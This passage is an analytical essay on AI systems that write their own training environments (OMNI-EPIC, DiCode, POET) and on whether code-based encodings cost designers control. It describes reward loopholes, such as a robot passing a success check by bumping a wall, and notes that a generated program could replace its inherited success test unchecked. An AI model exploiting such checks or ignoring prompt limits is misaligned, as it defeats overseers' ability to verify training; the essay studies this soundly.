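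The **success check** is a function the model writes along with the rest of the environment. (The paper's table of settings lists GPT-4o as the success detector, but in the published prompt the function is part of what the environment-writing model must produce.) Faldor and colleagues first tried using a model to judge success from pictures of the robot taken every second, but found it too inaccurate. They argue that a separate success function is less open to exploitation than the reward because the agent never trains on it. For example, a reward for running forward might include terms for speed and smooth leg movements, while the check only tests whether the robot got far enough.

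An agent can't learn to exploit a success check that plays no part in its training, but the check won't catch a mistake that the model also made in the reward. In one task, the robot has to push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The program gives a 10-point bonus for touching the wall, and the success check also passes if the robot is touching it. A robot that drives around the box and bumps into the wall gets the bonus and passes the check.

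### What stayed fixed

The researchers still determined several parts of the system:

- **The simulator.** Every program runs in PyBullet, which supplies the physics.
- **The robot.** It has six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. It receives small images, 64 pixels on each side, and the positions and speeds of its own joints.
- **The learning method**, an existing algorithm called DreamerV3, and the amount of training per task.
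- **The three seed tasks.**
- **The prompts**, including the worked examples of code and the instructions about what makes a task interesting.

The simulator and the robot work somewhat like bounds by construction, because the programs build on them. The instructions in the prompts only make some proposals more likely than others. For instance, when the model is prompted to propose tasks, it is told that the robot can push things but can't pick up, carry or stack them, and that tasks needing those skills are forbidden. Yet in the longest run it proposed picking up debris on a building site, carrying a heavy ball back across a field and taking cubes off a conveyor belt. The program for the debris task counts touching a brick as picking it up.

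The same list of instructions asks for designs that "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". This is the only safety instruction in the published prompts for the main loop, so the later steps of judging interestingness and writing the code would not catch a proposal that ignored it. A toy robot in a physics simulator can do little harm, but in a system where harm was possible, this instruction might work no better than the one about picking things up.

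Faldor and colleagues say that OMNI-EPIC is "not yet Darwin Complete", mainly because of the simulator. They propose next letting the model generate any code at all, including code that downloads, installs and modifies simulators or writes new ones. They say this will take smarter models. The change would also remove the first item from the list above, but programs that can install software carry risks that a robot task confined to PyBullet mostly avoids.

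### Two hundred tasks without training

To see how varied the tasks become, Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 iterations without training any agents. They assumed that the robot learned every task, and they left out tasks whose code didn't run. This saved a lot of computing time, but the run is only evidence of what the models propose. Some of the tasks, including the one with the heavy ball, were probably impossible for this robot. The models also had no failed tasks to learn from.

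The tasks formed loose clusters, such as kicking balls into goals, pushing or delivering objects to a target, and crossing platforms and rough terrain. Within a cluster, tasks varied in setting, number of objects and time limit. Many included moving platforms, buttons, levers or moving obstacles, although no seed task had a moving object.

Faldor and colleagues take the moving objects as a sign that the system goes well beyond its seeds. But the prompts contain worked examples of code, one of which has a boat that crosses lava when the robot presses a button. The prompt for proposing tasks also includes an instruction to be specific about how any moving objects move. So the models had both moving objects and buttons in their prompts before they proposed any.

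To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into a list of numbers and reduced each list to a point on a flat map. They then divided the map into a grid and counted the squares that contained at least one task. They compared OMNI-EPIC with two other versions, one without the archive and one without the instructions and judge for interestingness, and ran each version three times. OMNI-EPIC filled more squares than either at all five grid sizes they tried.

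The gap looks real, but three runs per version support it less firmly than the reported statistics suggest. The reported p < 0.05 is from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups. With three runs against three, the exact test can't go below 0.05 even if every run of one version beats every run of the other, so the reported value must come from an approximation or from more than one measurement per run.

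The measure also gives credit for descriptions that the code doesn't match. The building site's description includes an excavator that swings its arm and bucket through half a circle, but in the program the excavator is a sphere that moves in a circle. A richly worded description can move a task to a new square on the map even when its program is close to one already in the archive.

### Five runs with training

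Faldor and colleagues also ran the full system five times with real training. These runs were much shorter, around 25 tasks each. In the one they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 as uninteresting.

The proposals seem to adapt to the robot. In one run, after the robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge, later tasks about crossing platforms didn't ask it to push anything across them. The researchers also tried removing parts of the system. When the proposing model was given only the robot's successes, it kept suggesting tasks like those the robot had already failed, and the robot learned 7 tasks. When the model was given randomly chosen tasks instead of similar ones, the robot learned 5.

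When Faldor and colleagues removed the instruction to suggest learnable tasks, the robot learned none. This result is harder to interpret because the replacement prompt also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which would make tasks more difficult. They show one run of each variant, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Starting from an earlier network helped too. Across five repetitions with the same tasks, the robot learned a median of 63.2% of them when it started from a network trained on a similar task, and 36.8% when it started from scratch. The confidence intervals overlap (42.1 to 69.5 and 31.6 to 53.7), but POET also found a benefit from transferring walkers between courses.

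To measure progress over time, Faldor and colleagues adapted ANNECS, Wang and colleagues' count of the new environments that a system creates and eventually solves. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, counts only tasks that a language model also rates as interesting given the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both reduced versions over five runs each, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

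I don't think the curve supports that much.

The original POET's count also rose steadily at first and flattened only after thousands of iterations, so a steady rise over a couple of dozen tasks doesn't rule out a plateau. The added condition that tasks be interesting excluded none of the tasks OMNI-EPIC learned, which is unsurprising because a language model had already screened each task for interestingness. A task counts as "solved" here when a generated success check passes.

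Faldor and colleagues compared these checks with human judgement. Fifty paid participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Their judgements matched the success check 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the checks are too strict, like the one for the bridge, or too lenient, like the one for the wall.

The base rate makes the figure less reassuring. In the run described above, the check also passed 72.7% of the tasks that the robot trained on (16 of 22). If the participants watched videos from a similar run, a person who approved every video would have agreed with the check just as often.

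### Can it create any simulatable task?

The paper's abstract claims that OMNI-EPIC can in principle create "any simulatable learning task". The argument is that Python is Turing complete, so a Python program can compute any environment that a computer can simulate.

This is true of Python, and roughly true of the system that Faldor and colleagues hope to build. They accept that PyBullet limits the system they did build, OMNI-EPIC. Clune had complained that POET's simulator could never produce a world to swim in. OMNI-EPIC, for example, can describe such a world, but its program makes the water a solid blue floor.

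The simulator may limit the possible tasks less than it appears to, though. A program could draw a chessboard out of coloured boxes, calculate the opponent's moves in ordinary Python and have the robot choose its moves by driving onto squares. The physics would hardly matter, so a designer who wanted to rule out chess couldn't rely on PyBullet to do it.

All of this concerns the expressible set, whereas the experiments cover a small part of the proposal distribution. They used Claude 3 Opus, prompted to suggest robot tasks, and always started from the same three seeds and ran for at most 200 tasks. The proposals were varied and differed a good deal between runs, but nearly all involved moving around, pushing things, kicking balls or dodging obstacles. None of the published tasks is a logic puzzle or a mathematics problem, although Faldor and colleagues mention both as things the approach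 could produce.

They also can't rule out that the tasks resemble environments in the model's training data. They searched online for the same environments and found none, and they argue that the tasks would be useful for training even if they weren't new. They hypothesize that longer runs could produce new tasks indefinitely, because a growing archive would push the model away from what people have already written, but 200 tasks are too few to test this.

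Neither kind of evidence helps a designer much in predicting what such a system will generate. The expressible set excludes almost nothing, and the observed proposals come from one model that dates from early 2024. A newer model would have the same expressible set, but it would probably make fewer mistakes like the solid water and might propose quite different tasks.

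## The case that wider encodings give up control

A designer who can't predict what a generator will write might still want to know what it can never write. When the generator only adjusts numbers, a designer can often work this out before training starts. When it writes whole programs, there may be very little that it can't write. The argument that this difference matters for safety has four steps:

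1. A designer can inspect a small parameter space before training. A designer who has gone through it has seen every environment that the generator could propose.
2. Some properties hold for every setting in the space, and the designer can establish them without running anything, because no parameter affects them.
3. Arbitrary code has neither feature. There are far too many programs to go through, and a program can change anything that the surrounding system lets it touch.
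4. A designer who replaces the parameters with code therefore loses some assurances about the training tasks. They came free with a simple encoding and nobody had written them down as safety measures, so they can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up.

### A hundred thousand courses

A simplified version of POET's obstacle courses, with five parameters and ten possible settings for each, would have 100,000 possible courses. At one second per course, a computer could test them all in about 28 hours. The designer could then remove courses that crash the simulator or give a high score to a walker that hardly moves, and the generator could propose only the courses that remained.

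Such a test reveals only the loopholes that the walker running it can find. A better walker may later find one in a course that had looked fine, so the designer would have to repeat the test as the walkers improve.

The designer can also be certain of some things without testing. For example, no course can reward the walker for striking a human figure, because none of the five parameters places a human figure on the course or alters the reward. This holds however long the generator runs and however it picks its courses. The same reasoning excludes courses that reward theft, or anything else that can't be built out of gaps and stumps, so the designer doesn't have to think of each problem in advance.

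Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical even when environments aren't written as code. With ten parameters instead of five there are 10 billion courses, and testing them at one second each would take over 300 years. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, describe XLand2, a three-dimensional training environment with 25 billion possible tasks, which would take almost 800 years to test at the same rate. The real POET has random seeds and continuous roughness, so nobody could test all its courses either. But no setting of ten terrain parameters can put a human figure in a course, so the second step of the argument is much stronger than the first.

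Neither assurance holds for a system that accepts whole programs. There are about 10³⁹⁵ ways to write a 200-character text with the 95 printable characters on a keyboard. Nearly all are gibberish, but the ones that run are still far too many to test. A one-second test is also less informative for a program than for a parameter setting, because a program can count the steps and switch to a different reward after the ten-thousandth step. A program can also use a handful of lines to build a human figure out of a sphere and some cylinders and give the agent a point for each collision with it.

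The third step isn't true of all code, though. Eurekaverse's programs return only terrain and goal points, so they can't reward collisions with people, even though the number of possible terrains is enormous. OMNI-EPIC's programs write rewards and place objects, so nothing in the encoding rules out such a reward.

### Safety measures that nobody wrote down

This argument is reconstructed from papers that each supply part of it. The counting in the first step and the contrast with free-form programs in the third were added in the reconstruction. Clune's complaint in *AI-GAs* about everything POET's encoding left out rests on the same fact as both assurances, but he saw that fact as a drawback.

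*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) comes closest to the second and fourth steps. Lehman, who helped build POET, was writing about evolutionary computation, a family of methods that improve solutions by mutation and selection. One safety problem he considers is the negative side effect, where a system reaches its goal but does damage on the way. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room.

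Lehman points out that most simulated robot experiments have no vase to break. The world contains some walls and whatever the task requires, such as a light switch or tokens to collect. Negative side effects are therefore "often impossible by definition", since the robot can't damage itself or anything of importance. Researchers kept these worlds simple for reasons other than safety. According to Lehman, richer worlds are harder to model and take more computation to simulate, and the extra detail is usually irrelevant to the research question.

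Lehman makes a similar observation about exploration, where an agent can do damage while it is still learning. Researchers reduce the risk by building sparse worlds and adding guard rails to their physical robots, but they do this outside the formal scientific process and seldom publish it. This is nearly the fourth step, but Lehman doesn't apply it to systems that generate their own environments, and he mentions POET only as a possible source of tests for other agents.

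He also recommends keeping worlds sparse, but argues that if robots are going to work among people, researchers may need to put hazards into the simulation so that the robots can learn to avoid them. He suggests mazes with deep holes, or with fragile and valuable objects.

The argument from lost bounds has a problem. An encoding with no human figures can't reward the walker for striking one or penalize it for doing so, so a walker trained only on gaps and stumps has had no reason to avoid people. A bound on the training tasks is not enough for a designer who also cares about what the agent does after training.

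Researchers sometimes count a narrow scope as a safety measure. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to score better on programming benchmarks. Its safety section lists the agent's sandbox and the restriction of self-improvement to specific benchmarks and the agent's own Python code. However, this restriction is weaker than POET's cap on gap width because Python can express almost anything. The choice of benchmarks restricts what the researchers select for, while the sandbox restricts what the code can reach.

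### Control through incentives

The most detailed early discussion of control in such systems is *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), written by researchers at Uber, two of whom had worked on POET. The paper discusses whether anyone can constrain a system that keeps inventing so that its inventions are safe, and distinguishes three levels at which things can go wrong.

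The **ideal objective** is what the experimenter actually wants. It might be a solution to a practical problem or general AI, and it implicitly includes not causing harm.

The **explicit incentives** are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. In ordinary machine learning these stay close to the ideal objective, since someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, they are more like a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something worth having.

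The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can themselves learn. These may differ from both of the other levels.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the levels with biological evolution, treating it as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent, yet evolution produced human beings. Humans then acquired incentives of their own, such as hunger, which helped their ancestors survive. In rich countries today, more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

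Ecoffet and colleagues don't see this last divergence as simply a failure. Much of what people value, including justice, love and creativity, would disappear if humans devoted themselves entirely to having as many descendants as possible. Most work on AI safety tries to keep agents to the goals they were given, because a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous damage. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the designer of an open-ended system may sometimes want agents to outgrow its explicit incentives, so open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with this kind of safety work. Their evidence is a single case, though, and humans themselves judged that it turned out well.

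In their view, the designer influences the system indirectly, by setting incentives and conditions rather than specifying a product. They compare the designer to "the regulator of an economy" or an organization that allocates research funds. They also imagine two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. Nobody knows exactly how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk.

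Human intervention in evolution has had mixed results, so its history doesn't settle whether such indirect control can work. People bred wolves into dogs, and one breeding experiment produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that Australia released to control a pest wrecked ecosystems without affecting the pest.

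A generator that writes rewards, as OMNI-EPIC's does, makes the designer's influence even more indirect. The designer shapes the agent's incentives only through instructions to the language model, and the agent learns from a reward that the designer may never have read. The 2020 paper predates such systems and doesn't discuss this extra layer.

#### Encoding as something to study

Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying how predictable the products of open-ended AI are, and how changing its incentives or encoding affects what it discovers. They want researchers to do this in low-stakes systems, before anyone has a system that could produce general AI. So in 2020, two of the people who had argued for wider encodings considered the encoding's effect on control an open question.

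One experiment they suggest is to run a search for a fixed period, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds. If the copies diverge widely, a designer can learn little about one run by watching another. A second is to vary a system's settings widely and look for any that reliably steer the outcome. A third is to train a controller that takes an exact statement of an ideal objective and outputs incentives that lead to it. They admit that this skips the hard part, which is stating the objective exactly.

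They also propose a benchmark, Selective Discovery, which tests whether a search can find good solutions without evaluating forbidden ones. It would build on an earlier system that evolves pictures to fill a set of niches, each for a different kind of image. The experimenter would give the search lists of desirable and undesirable niches, and the search would have to reach a high score in every desirable niche without discovering a high-scoring picture for any undesirable one. In a simpler version, the search would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall.

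This is a stricter requirement than filtering. A filter that discards a robot only after it crashes has already failed the benchmark. Any search passes automatically if its encoding is too narrow to represent the forbidden items, but a search over a wide encoding has to learn where the forbidden region lies without entering it, perhaps by using the similarities between niches. Ecoffet and colleagues designed the benchmark for agents and pictures, but it would also suit generated environments.

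The paper acknowledges offering few confident recommendations. It supports the claim that control over open-ended systems is indirect and poorly understood, but it doesn't show that narrow encodings would improve control.

### Judging outputs that don't exist yet

A more formal argument starts from a definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind. They imagine an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the output at time T after seeing the outputs up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

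- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. For an observer who stops learning at time t, there is always a less predictable output still to come.
- **Learnability.** For every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always improves the prediction.

E stands for the average over any randomness in the outputs. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned that the picture is random, it does not become less predictable.

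Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, apply the definition to safety. For common measures of error, a larger error means that the observer gave the output a lower probability. Writing Pₜ(A) for the probability that an observer at time t gives to output A, the novelty condition becomes:

for every t and every t′ > t, there is a t* > t′ with E[Pₜ(A at t*)] < E[Pₜ(A at t′)]

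The designer's judgement at time t that the system is safe rests on what the designer then expects it to produce. Under the condition, some later output will always be further from those expectations, so the judgement gradually ceases to apply. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which turns out to be the recipe for a dangerous virus. People who start the system can't foresee which discoveries it will make, so they can't say in advance that all will be safe. Sheth and colleagues add that tests of a system's alignment also go out of date as it acquires new skills.

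Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness does not guarantee that a designer's judgement will ever fail. A judgement fails only when the average error passes the level it can tolerate, and the error can keep rising without reaching that level. Suppose the average error is 2 − 1/(T − t). It is 1 one step ahead, 1.5 two steps ahead and about 1.67 three steps ahead, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 2. This system meets both of the definition's conditions, so it is open-ended, but a designer whose judgement tolerates an average error of 2 would never have to withdraw it.

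Unpredictable systems also aren't necessarily harmful. Their surprises are dangerous when the set of things they can do includes dangerous ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is one of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system. It kept finding strategies that professionals didn't expect, but all of them consisted of legal moves on a Go board. A predictable system can still be dangerous, such as a robot that hits anyone who comes near it.

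The designer of the five-parameter courses can't predict which course the generator will propose a month from now, but can still be sure that it won't reward hitting people. A bound by construction covers everything the encoding can express, so it doesn't depend on prediction and still holds under Sheth and colleagues' condition. Once the generator can write anything, the designer has to rely on expectations about what it will write, and those go out of date. Sheth and colleagues compare open-ended AI with conventional AI, not one encoding with another, so the connection to encodings is also part of the reconstruction.

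#### What supporters of open-endedness say

Hughes and colleagues strongly favour open-ended systems. They argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and like Wang and colleagues, they blame POET's encoding for its eventual plateau. Yet in their section on safety, they concede much of what critics claim.

They write that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective for a person to modify and are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They consider directing such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended an unsolved problem. They also compare open-ended search to very aggressive exploration, which could produce knowledge with dangerous uses. The danger grows when a system acts on the world directly. They note that the best current systems work in narrow, simulated environments, and that understanding the dangers becomes critical as training moves to broader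 simulations or the real world. This implies that narrowness has provided some protection, though they don't propose preserving it.

Hughes and colleagues mainly reply that safety and usefulness require the same things. People have to understand what a system produces to supervise it. If they stop understanding, they can no longer learn from the outputs, and the system no longer counts as open-ended from a human point of view. Similarly, a system that nobody can direct may produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard solving these problems as a minimum specification, and say that nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that doesn't meet it.

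This gives developers a reason to work on safety, but the two goals only partly coincide. A system that is learnable in their sense only has to become more predictable as people see more of it, so it could remain mostly mysterious. And a task that rewards an agent for deceiving people could be easy to understand and useful to somebody.

They also expect some problems to be impossible to foresee, particularly those that emerge from people and AI systems building on each other's work. For these problems, they recommend systems that become safer as they encounter failures. That aim is reasonable where failures are small and recoverable, but it is the opposite approach from a bound by construction, which works before the first failure.

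### Keeping new tasks close to old ones

If the encoding no longer limits what a generator can propose, a designer could instead limit how far each proposal departs from what is already familiar. Sheth and colleagues suggest two ways to do this, but only as directions for research.

The first is constrained exploration, in which the system would search only within a small distance, ε, of behaviour already known to be safe. Its measure of novelty would depend on both this distance and the difference from past outputs. Designers could define the safe region mathematically in simple domains, but in complicated ones, such as those involving language, they might have to ask a language model to estimate the risk.

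The second is a complexity budget, which caps how much successive outputs can differ or how quickly they can become more complicated. It is meant to let human supervisors keep up and to stop failures from compounding over a long run.

POET already had something like a complexity budget, although Wang and colleagues introduced it to help the walkers learn. A mutation could change the width of a gap by at most 0.4, but 25 mutations could still take a gap from nothing to the maximum of 10, and without that maximum the gaps could go on growing. A fixed safe region limits the total change, unless the system expands the region by adding each accepted output to the list of things known to be safe.

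Distance is also much harder to measure when environments are written as code. Two gap widths that differ by 0.4 produce similar courses, but changing one plus sign to a minus can make a program that rewarded a robot for its speed towards a platform reward it for moving away. A limit on edits to the text would allow this change but block a harmless rewrite that gave every variable a clearer name. Designers would have to run the programs and compare the behaviours they produce, or rely on a judge that can itself be wrong.

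### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between speed (how fast the system generates new outputs), novelty (how original they are) and safety (how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm). Improving any two, they write, "necessarily degrades the third" because of the nature of open-ended exploration. They conclude that developers should state which one they are giving up, and that the choice should depend on the application. A game might favour novelty, while drug discovery should move slowly and carefully.

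The example given for this claim is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users can share add-on skills through a public registry. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users and the registry more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Growth outpaced security in this case, but there is no slower or less inventive registry to compare it with, so the example can't show that a trade-off was unavoidable.

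They also don't prove the trilemma, which is probably false as stated. A developer who buys twice as many computers can generate and check environments twice as fast, with the same novelty and safety. Enhanced POET is a better counterexample, because it made the courses far more varied without weakening the guarantee that every course rewards moving forward. That guarantee is built into how the courses are constructed, so it holds however fast they are generated.

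The trilemma is more plausible when safety depends on examining outputs one at a time. Faster generation then produces more outputs to examine, and more novel outputs take longer to understand, so a fixed number of examiners must slow the system down or let more mistakes through. A designer who has replaced a short list of parameters with unrestricted code is in this situation.

Sheth and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or destroy what makes them useful. They ask for early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development, and say this could prevent both harm and hasty overregulation. They accept that open-ended methods can improve safety, for example by generating varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses before deployment. But the same capacity for novelty can also produce failures nobody anticipated, and they think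 people still need to plan for these despite the benefits.

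## The case for code inside a fixed engine

A designer who can't examine every generated program can still limit what the programs can access. In this middle position, a language model writes code that can access only a simulator, through a set interface, and the designer controls both the simulator and the interface.

Clune proposed an early version of this idea in *AI-GAs*, suggesting that generated worlds stay inside a physics simulator. He expected this to make the search smaller and the learned skills more relevant and easier for people to understand. The last reason, which Clune gives only half a sentence, comes closest to a safety argument, since people can supervise an agent more easily when they can follow what it has learned.

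*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a system of this kind called DiCode. Faldor and Cully had both worked on OMNI-EPIC, whose programs also ran in a fixed simulator but defined their own rewards. OMNI-EPIC is designed to produce an ever larger collection of interesting tasks, whereas DiCode trains a single agent to play one existing game, and every level it generates is practice for that game.

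Craftax is a survival game built for reinforcement learning research. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and armour, has to eat, drink and sleep, and fights down through nine floors to a boss called the Necromancer. The game rewards 67 achievements, worth 226 points in total, with rewards ranging from 1 point for collecting wood to 8 for defeating the Necromancer. Agents in worlds like this tend to improve quickly and then stall.

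### From a parent level to a training batch

DiCode keeps an archive of levels and records how often the agent succeeds at each. The researchers wrote the first four levels, which cover gathering, fighting, crafting and survival. New levels go through five steps.

In DiCode, a level can become a parent if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time and on each of any existing offspring less than a quarter of the time. The second condition keeps one successful branch from taking over the archive. DiCode picks among the eligible levels with probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when p is 50%. If the agent's success rates on three eligible levels are 50%, 80% and 95%, the scores are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.0475, so DiCode picks the first about 55% of the time, the second 35% and the third 10%.

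A language model, Qwen3-235B, writes a description of each new level after reading the rules of Craftax, a description of the parent level, and the agent's success rates on both the parent and the full game. Its instructions are to identify one bottleneck in the full game and make one main change to the parent. It can keep the goal and give the agent more help, reduce the goal, add a new requirement, or vary the level so that the agent can't rely on memorizing it. The description has to be exact enough for another model to implement without guessing.

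The same model then turns the description into a Python program, using the code of similar levels as examples.

DiCode tests each program in a trial run, where the agent plays the level briefly, and discards programs that crash. About 60% pass. Unlike OMNI-EPIC, DiCode doesn't try to repair the rest, because Mitsides and colleagues found that repairs weren't worth the computation. It requests 12 programs for every 10 places and fills about 71% of the places with new levels. Old levels fill the rest.

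Training introduces new levels every second round. In those rounds, 53% of the simulated players try new levels, 27% replay archived levels and 20% play the real game. In the other rounds, 80% replay archived levels and 20% play the real game.

DiCode does not test whether a level is winnable before the agent trains on it. The agent fails an impossible level every time, and the resulting score of zero makes DiCode unlikely to use that level again. Finding bad levels by training on them wastes a little computing time when a level is merely impossible, but it would be a poor way to find a level that taught the agent something harmful.

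### What a program can change

The table shows who controls each part of a DiCode level.

| Part of the level | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Terrain, resources and placement of monsters | Generated program |
| Starting floor, inventory, attributes and spells | Generated program |
| Strength of monsters, speed of hunger, kills needed to open a ladder | Generated program, through 12 settings |
| How fighting, crafting, movement and hunger work | Game engine |
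| The player's 43 actions | Game engine |
| The 67 achievements and their points | Game engine |
| The goal | Generated program, as a combination of achievements |
| The reward formula | Researchers |

Mitsides and colleagues write that the generated code redefines combat formulas and the conditions for unlocking new floors, but in the published interface a program changes the rules only by setting 12 numbers. These include multipliers for the monsters' health and damage and the number of monsters the player must kill before the next ladder opens. A program can therefore double the damage zombies do but can't give them poison, and the prompt tells the model that it can't rewrite how the game works, for example to make zombies fly.

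For rules, DiCode's encoding is a list of parameters, much like POET's. Code makes a difference in the layout, where a program can place blocks with loops and conditions and build a different world in each episode.

POET also set a maximum for each of its parameters, while DiCode mostly enforces minimums. In DiCode, for example, monsters can't have less than 1% of their normal health, but a zombie can have a million times its normal health. This hardly matters in Craftax, since the agent would lose.

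A goal is a set of achievements that the agent must complete in one episode. The 67 achievements form about 1.5 × 10²⁰ possible sets, too many to check, and many of them are impossible to complete. But anyone can read the 67 names in a few minutes and be sure that no goal requires anything else. The ten terrain parameters in the previous section also have too many settings to test, though some guarantees hold for every setting.

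The strength of the guarantees also depends on how the code is written. Each level is a Python class that inherits its success test and ending condition from a class the researchers wrote, and Python lets a class replace anything it inherits. A comment in the researchers' code describes the inherited success test as the "default logic". The prompt tells the language model which parts to write, but the trial run only catches crashes, so a program that replaced the success test could pass. The designer can close this gap by making the training code ignore any replacement, so that the code enforces the whole limit. Until then, part of the limit depends on the model following its prompt, and OMNI-EPIC's model ignored its instruction about picking things up.

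### Paying the agent to pursue the goal

Generated levels use the ordinary Craftax rewards, which can distract the agent from the skill a level is meant to teach. Suppose a level gives the agent a sword and places it near a gnome warrior so that it can learn to fight one. Craftax gives 3 points for defeating the warrior, but it also rewards collecting wood, eating, drinking and many other easy things. Mitsides and colleagues explain that, without a separate incentive to complete the goal, the agent collects the easy rewards instead of practicing the fight. The level is then no more useful than the real game.

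It also misleads the language model. When the agent keeps failing at a level, the model can't distinguish a level that is too hard from one the agent isn't attempting. It might make the fight easier, which wouldn't help an agent that never goes near the gnome.

DiCode therefore pays a bonus for completing the goal. The reward on a generated level λ is

r(s, a) = r_Craftax(s, a) · I_init + I_success · B

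I_success is 1 when the agent completes the goal and 0 otherwise. I_init is 0 for any achievement that the starting state already satisfies, so an agent that starts with a pickaxe can't earn the points for making one. The size of the bonus, B, depends on how well the agent is doing:

B = max(d, 2R)

The bonus is the larger of 2R and d, where R is the agent's expected score on the real game in the previous round and d is a minimum. Suppose d is 10. Early in training, when the agent scores about 3 on the real game, 2R is 6, so the bonus is 10. When the agent scores 20, the bonus is 40, and when it scores 45, the bonus is 90.

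The bonus has to grow because completing the goal also ends the episode. Suppose the agent that scores 20 on the real game could earn about the same on the gnome level by ignoring the gnome. Without a bonus, killing the gnome after earning 4 points would end the episode with a score of 7, so the agent would do better to leave it alone. With the bonus, the agent would get 47. A fixed bonus of 10 would give it 17, which is still less than 20, so an agent that could earn more by ignoring the gnome would go back to gathering wood.

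Doubling R also makes the goal worth attempting when the agent sometimes fails. In the worst case, an agent that pursues the goal gives up all its ordinary points and gets the bonus with probability q. Its expected reward is then 2R × q, which exceeds R if q is above one half. Usually it will earn some ordinary points along the way, so the attempt is worthwhile at a lower q. Delay reduces the value of the bonus, however. With DiCode's discount factor of 0.999, a bonus 700 steps away counts for about half its value.

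The researchers fixed the formula, but the language model picks which achievements earn the bonus. Drinking water is worth 1 point in Craftax. If the model made drinking water the goal of a level when the agent was scoring 20, it would be worth 41. Levels that easy are of little use in DiCode, since the agent would soon master them and the levels' scores would drop, but the reward formula doesn't rule them out.

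### Results in Craftax

Mitsides and colleagues trained each method for two billion steps and tested it on 1,024 unseen worlds. DiCode's agents scored 48.55 on average over eight runs, about 17% higher than the 41.59 of the best alternative, which was ordinary training on random Craftax worlds without a curriculum. Three established curriculum methods did no better than ordinary training. They could only choose among the game's random seeds, which change the terrain but not the rules or the player's starting equipment.

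The difference is larger for achievements that depend on preparation:

| Achievement | DiCode | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines (the third floor) | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The levels got harder as the agent improved. An early one gave the agent workstations and nearby materials for making iron armour. Once the agent was good at it, the model wrote a new version without these aids and with a longer list of goals. A later level added more monsters, and another after that sent the agent down to the Gnomish Mines. The average success rate on the training levels stayed near 50% throughout.

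DiCode's agents are still far from mastering the game. They scored 48.55 out of 226 points, or about 21%, up from 18% for ordinary training. A DiCode run also took around 32 hours, compared with 9 for ordinary training on the same hardware, mostly because training on many different levels at once is slower and the system had to recompile its code whenever new levels arrived. The comparison gives each method the same number of steps, so it doesn't show how well ordinary training would do if it also ran for 32 hours. But DiCode's agents played the real game better even though they spent only a fifth of their steps on it.

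Mitsides and colleagues then changed one part of DiCode at a time, with five runs for each version:

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't reshape worlds | 42.82 |
| Model gets no parent level and no information about the agent | 41.12 |

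When parents were chosen at random, success against the gnome warrior fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and against the archer from 11.2% to 0.1%. Apparently the late skills need a particular sequence of levels, while the early ones can be learned through many different sequences.

The last version in the table can write every program that the full system can and lacks only the information that steers its proposals, yet it scores no better than ordinary training. The whole 17% gain therefore depends on the proposal distribution. Widening the range of programs the system could write contributed nothing without a way to steer proposals toward the useful ones.

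The version that only sets goals is the most informative for a designer deciding how much control to give up. The model could still choose achievements, and the bonus still applied, but each level started like the ordinary game and followed its rules. Most of the gain disappeared. Mitsides and colleagues conclude that DiCode's advantage comes mainly from reshaping the environment. However, this version prevents the model from changing either the starting state or the rules, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If better starting equipment accounts for the whole gain, a designer could lock the 12 rule settings without losing any of it.

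### Narrower interfaces

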